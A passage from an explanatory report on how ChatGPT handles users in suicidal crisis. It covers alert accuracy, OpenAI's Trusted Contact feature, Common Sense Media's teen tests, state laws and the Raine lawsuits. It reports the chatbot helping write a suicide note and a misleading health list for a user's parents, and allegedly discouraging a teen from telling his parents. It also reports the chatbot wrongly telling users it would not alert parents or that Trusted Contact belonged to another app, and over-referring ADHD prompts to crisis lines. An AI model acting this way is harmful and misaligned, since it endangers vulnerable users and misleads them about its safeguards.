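| 135,000 users with a stated plan (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.12 million | 0.9 million | 12% |

Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1% raises the share of correct alerts to about 57%. The last row shows what could happen under Reiley's narrower rule. If only a tenth of the 1.35 million had stated a plan, about 12% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, as before, because those cases are rarer. But a stated plan may be easier to recognise than general despair, and if false flags also fell tenfold, the share would return to 57%.

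Human review could remove many of the false alerts before anyone outside the company heard of them. Reviewing the 10.2 million weekly alerts in the first row at ten minutes each would take about 42,500 people working 40 hours a week, and the 2.1 million in the second would take about 8,800. In the first case, strangers would also read the private conversations of 9 million people a week who had shown no explicit signs of planning suicide. The *Tarasoff* court accepted unnecessary warnings as "a reasonable price to pay" for lives saved, but it was considering therapists who see dozens of patients each.

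Even a correct alert would mean only that the user had shown the signs, and most people who show them will not die by suicide. The detector would also miss 135,000 of the 1.35 million. A company could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for an alert, but it would also send more false alerts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. Its *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes signals that are subtle or spread over many messages. Sophie's message about Thanksgiving was explicit on its own, which makes it about the easiest kind for software to find.

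### Whom to alert

The police are the worst recipient for alerts that are mostly wrong, because sending officers to millions of homes by mistake would be unacceptable. They can reach someone quickly if the company knows where that person is, and there may be no alternative when an attempt is about to happen, but Sophie was planning hers for weeks later. Lior reports that in 2025 OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which would have excluded a user who threatened only herself. Reiley favoured alerting the authorities when she spoke to RTÉ. By the time of her interview with Hepburn, she was also considering whether a human helper could join the conversation, and said she did not know the answer.

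Referral alone is at the other extreme. A mistaken referral is only a minor irritation to the user, so a chatbot can make referrals freely. But as Sophie's case showed, referral depends on the user to act. Reiley raises the idea of a firmer version, in which the chatbot would withhold further advice until the user had completed a safety plan. This would at least make someone like Sophie stop and write down whom she could call. It might not have delayed her for long, given that she later had ChatGPT write a convincing list of healthy habits for her parents.

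Having a contact chosen in advance removes much of the objection about consent. Lior suggests that even adults might have to name one, and OpenAI has since introduced an optional version, Trusted Contact. A false alarm would usually lead to an awkward phone call, although it could be dangerous if the contact turned out to be abusive. But people determined to hide their distress will not sign up, and by November Sophie was hiding hers from her parents and her best friend. She might have named one of them earlier, when she was using ChatGPT for recipes and training plans. A company that wants this to work should therefore ask users to name a contact while they are well.

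When a user states a suicide plan, the best first step seems to be bringing a crisis counsellor into the chat. Miers and Yeh, who oppose new liability, cite research that favours a similar arrangement, with software flagging the risk and trained people stepping in. The counsellor could ask the questions that ChatGPT never asked Sophie, discover a false alarm within minutes, and involve a relative or the emergency services only if the user's answers showed a need. Bringing in a counsellor by mistake would do little harm if the user could refuse to talk to them.

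Connecting users to a human counsellor would still require thousands of trained staff, and it would have put Sophie back in touch with the kind of person she was avoiding. She might have closed the chat. But she had also written that she did not want to die, and a counsellor could have started from that.

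## What OpenAI and lawmakers have changed since

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, a feature that lets ChatGPT alert a friend or relative when an adult user is in danger. OpenAI chose this over bringing in a crisis counsellor.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. An adult user opens the settings and names one other adult.
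2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
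5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

This design meets several of the objections to alerts. The user agrees to it in advance, a person checks each case, and the message goes to someone the user trusts instead of the police. ChatGPT tells users that an alert may follow, so OpenAI is not deceiving them. But the warning also gives users time to think of an explanation if they want to hide the crisis, and they can remove their contact at any time.

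### Whether it would have helped Sophie

By November 2024 Sophie was hiding her plan from everyone, so she probably would not have enrolled then. She might have enrolled earlier that year, but only if she had known about the feature and seen a reason to use it.

An alert could have done the most good in November, if she had already chosen someone to receive it. Nobody close to her knew that she was suicidal, and the date she had given was about three weeks away, so even a slow review would have left time to act.

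After December, Sophie's parents would have learned less from an alert because they already knew she had been suicidal. They would not have learned from it that she had named a date, was keeping this from her therapist, or had asked for help with a note. Sophie had persuaded them that the crisis was passing, so an alert in January could still have mattered as evidence that it was not. Her best friend, who did not know how bad things were, would have learned more from the same alert, but Trusted Contact allows only one contact.

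All this assumes that the software would have flagged her messages and the reviewers would have agreed. Her November message was explicit enough that they should have.

### Who knows about it, and who would use it

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR in August 2026 that Trusted Contact was "kind of a small step in the right direction." She mainly criticized it for leaving the responsibility with the user. Anyone can avoid it by opening a second account, and users could become more distressed if the person they choose doesn't accept the invitation. She would rather see OpenAI work with existing crisis services, so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what was going on.

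Wilcox also thinks OpenAI should offer the feature to everyone before they are in an emergency. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that its reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. When a colleague then opened a new account, the set-up process let her choose a voice but did not mention the feature. She asked about it aloud, and ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

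OpenAI said that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is probably too late for someone like Sophie. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to accept such a suggestion because they often believe they are a burden to others.

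A handful of journalists is a small sample. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing adoption figures, but it has told NPR only that it has seen "good adoption".

The evidence is more encouraging for people who already have support. Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie's log, tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues ran focus groups with members of their peer support groups, many of whom now sometimes turn to chatbots. The participants wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. But by joining a support group, they had already reached out to other people in a way that Sophie could not bring herself to.

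### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an alert system for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can be notified when the software detects signs of acute distress. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features for users aged 13 to 17. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of the non-profit Common Sense Media said that parents who believed the publicity would expect the chatbot to "tell you if your kid is in trouble".

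His organisation's report, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), found that it often did not. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

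The testers did receive alerts on two other accounts, which they used for weeks to run mental health prompts. Before the August launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these called for a crisis resource. The testers received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from the other account, including 251 that called for a crisis resource, and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic.

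The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying than the figure that led news coverage, two alerts in 450 prompts. That figure makes the system look worse than it was, because all those prompts came from one account and a parent does not need 251 messages to learn that a child is in danger. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. Requiring several signs would be an understandable way to limit false alarms, since most users are in no danger, but it would miss a teenager's first disclosure.

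OpenAI gave another explanation, saying that a newly linked account can take several hours to start sending alerts because the company first checks the parent's identity. "Could you imagine if we connected a teen to the wrong parent", its representative asked in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, but it did not say how many, which is the figure that matters most. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, so the test cannot separate the effect of history from the effects of linking time and subscription.

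Even so, the delay is a serious flaw if parents don't know about it, and OpenAI mentioned it on its help pages only after the test. ChatGPT also told a tester on a linked account that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believed this would confide in ChatGPT without realizing that their parents might be alerted.

Faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media found that with some mental health apps made for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes of a first disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users presumably expect such a call.

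Nobody has published a similar test of Trusted Contact, which serves adults and has its own reviewers. But OpenAI says the feature builds on the parental alerts, and an adult in Sophie's position would need it to work on the first disclosure.

### How ChatGPT now answers users in crisis

In her November 2025 interview with Frances, Whiteside described what she would want a chatbot to do. It should first work out whether the person plans to act today or has suicidal thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, it should offer to connect the person to a crisis counsellor and help them through the next ten minutes. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should steer them towards other people, and it should keep reminding them that it is a machine. She also wanted it to share stories from people who survived suicidal thoughts and teach simple ways to calm down. She said the companies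 should help pay for crisis services so that trained staff are ready to take over.

She also wants chatbots to decline requests to play a therapist like Harry, and to ask users who in their lives they could talk to instead. That could help someone who hasn't yet begun to rely on the persona. It could also have a drawback, since Chi and colleagues found that instructing a model to act as a therapist made its replies slightly less endorsing and better at offering another view.

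The first step in Whiteside's proposal depends on asking questions, but ChatGPT now asks far fewer on teenagers' accounts. Common Sense Media ran the same 201 crisis prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the August launch, and testers scored each reply.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
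| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

In replies on suicide and self-harm alone, the share naming a crisis line fell from 88% to 77%, while the share giving any resource stayed at 88%. In replies on depression, the share naming a crisis line fell from 63% to 3%. The drop for depression is more troubling for a case like Sophie's, because a depressed user may say a lot before mentioning suicide.

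The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of their advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. More replies also urged the user to tell an adult, as Reiley and Whiteside would want. But ChatGPT was already urging Sophie to reach out to someone in 2024, and the failure Whiteside saw in the log was that it didn't ask why she wouldn't. By September 2026 it was even less likely to ask a teenager such a question.

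The teenage settings may not explain the differences between the two rounds, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. Common Sense Media also did not measure how closely its scorers agreed, and the test provides little evidence about adults. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The hour-long chats in this test were designed to find out when an alert would arrive, and they were short compared with Sophie's months with Harry.

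Other companies' chatbots have had similar problems. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

### What the law requires

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are programs that keep up a human-like relationship with their users. Both laws require chatbot operators to refer users in crisis to help, but not to escalate their cases.

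New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies that run them must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. These rules protect adults as well as children. But the law defines a companion partly as a system that asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so it is unclear whether the law covers a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

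California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a broader definition, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit, though OpenAI could dispute this. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide content, and it must include referring users of any age to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

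If these laws had been in force in 2024, ChatGPT would have met their main requirement in Sophie's case, because it gave her a crisis line number. California's rule on suicide content might have applied to the note, and New York's reminders might have interrupted her long sessions with Harry, but neither law would have required anyone to tell her parents.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is mainly about children. As introduced in October 2025, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also require chatbots, including general ones used by adults, to disclose regularly that they are not human, and would bar them from claiming to be licensed professionals such as therapists. Those rules would directly affect a persona like Harry, but the bill contains no duty to alert anyone.

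Reiley's own requests go further than either state law.

| What Reiley has asked for | What OpenAI offers | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| A route to a human after a stated plan | Referral to crisis lines, and an alert if the user has set up Trusted Contact | Referral only |
| A safety plan before any further advice | Not among its announced safeguards | Nothing |
| Refusal to write suicide notes | Says it refuses instructions for self-harm, but doesn't mention notes | California's rule on suicide content may cover them |
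| More pushback | Training to calm conversations and guide users to help | Nothing |
| Reminders that the system is not a person | Reminders for teenagers | New York: all users of AI companions. California: mainly minors |
| Clinicians setting the standards | Advice from more than 260 physicians and from psychologists | California requires evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation |

The break reminders may be rarer than the table suggests. Common Sense Media's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the August launch and saw only two reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

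### The Raine case and other lawsuits

Courts may demand more than legislatures have. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them, whereas in Sophie's log it urged her to reach out. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others for coordinated handling, although Adam's father opposed this, and paused them all until a judge could take charge. Judge Ethan Schulman, who took charge, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the litigation was continuing.

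The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A careful manufacturer can still be liable for harm caused by a defective product. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, which would free it from that stricter standard. The families also allege negligence, so they could still try to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which would be closer to the standard for therapists.

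The newest suit in the group concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it later helped him prepare posts to appear after his death. If this is true, ChatGPT was still failing in the way it did when it helped with Sophie's note, more than a year after her death.

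On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them to the states' recently settled claims against Meta.

### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

Miers and Yeh predict that companies fearing lawsuits will push crisis lines or end conversations. This is plausible, because families can sue over a conversation that went wrong but not over a helpful one that never took place. Common Sense Media's results only partly support the prediction. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the clinicians thought none of them needed one. Its replies to teenagers also became shorter, with fewer questions. But overall it named crisis lines less often, while lawsuits against OpenAI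 were increasing. If fear of liability were the main influence on its answers, it should have named them more often.

The argument for legal pressure is that voluntary features reach few of the people who most need them. OpenAI decides how visibly to offer Trusted Contact and whether to publish any figures on it. Reiley expects companies to avoid safeguards that reduce use, and the fact that new users don't hear about Trusted Contact somewhat supports her view. Even under a legal duty, though, people could still evade an alert by opening a second account or switching to another company's chatbot.

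A law could more easily make companies let every new user name a contact, and report how many people enrol, how many alerts go out and how many prove mistaken. That would cost little and would not push a chatbot to end a conversation. California has taken a first step by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count would include referrals like those Harry made in its conversations with Sophie.
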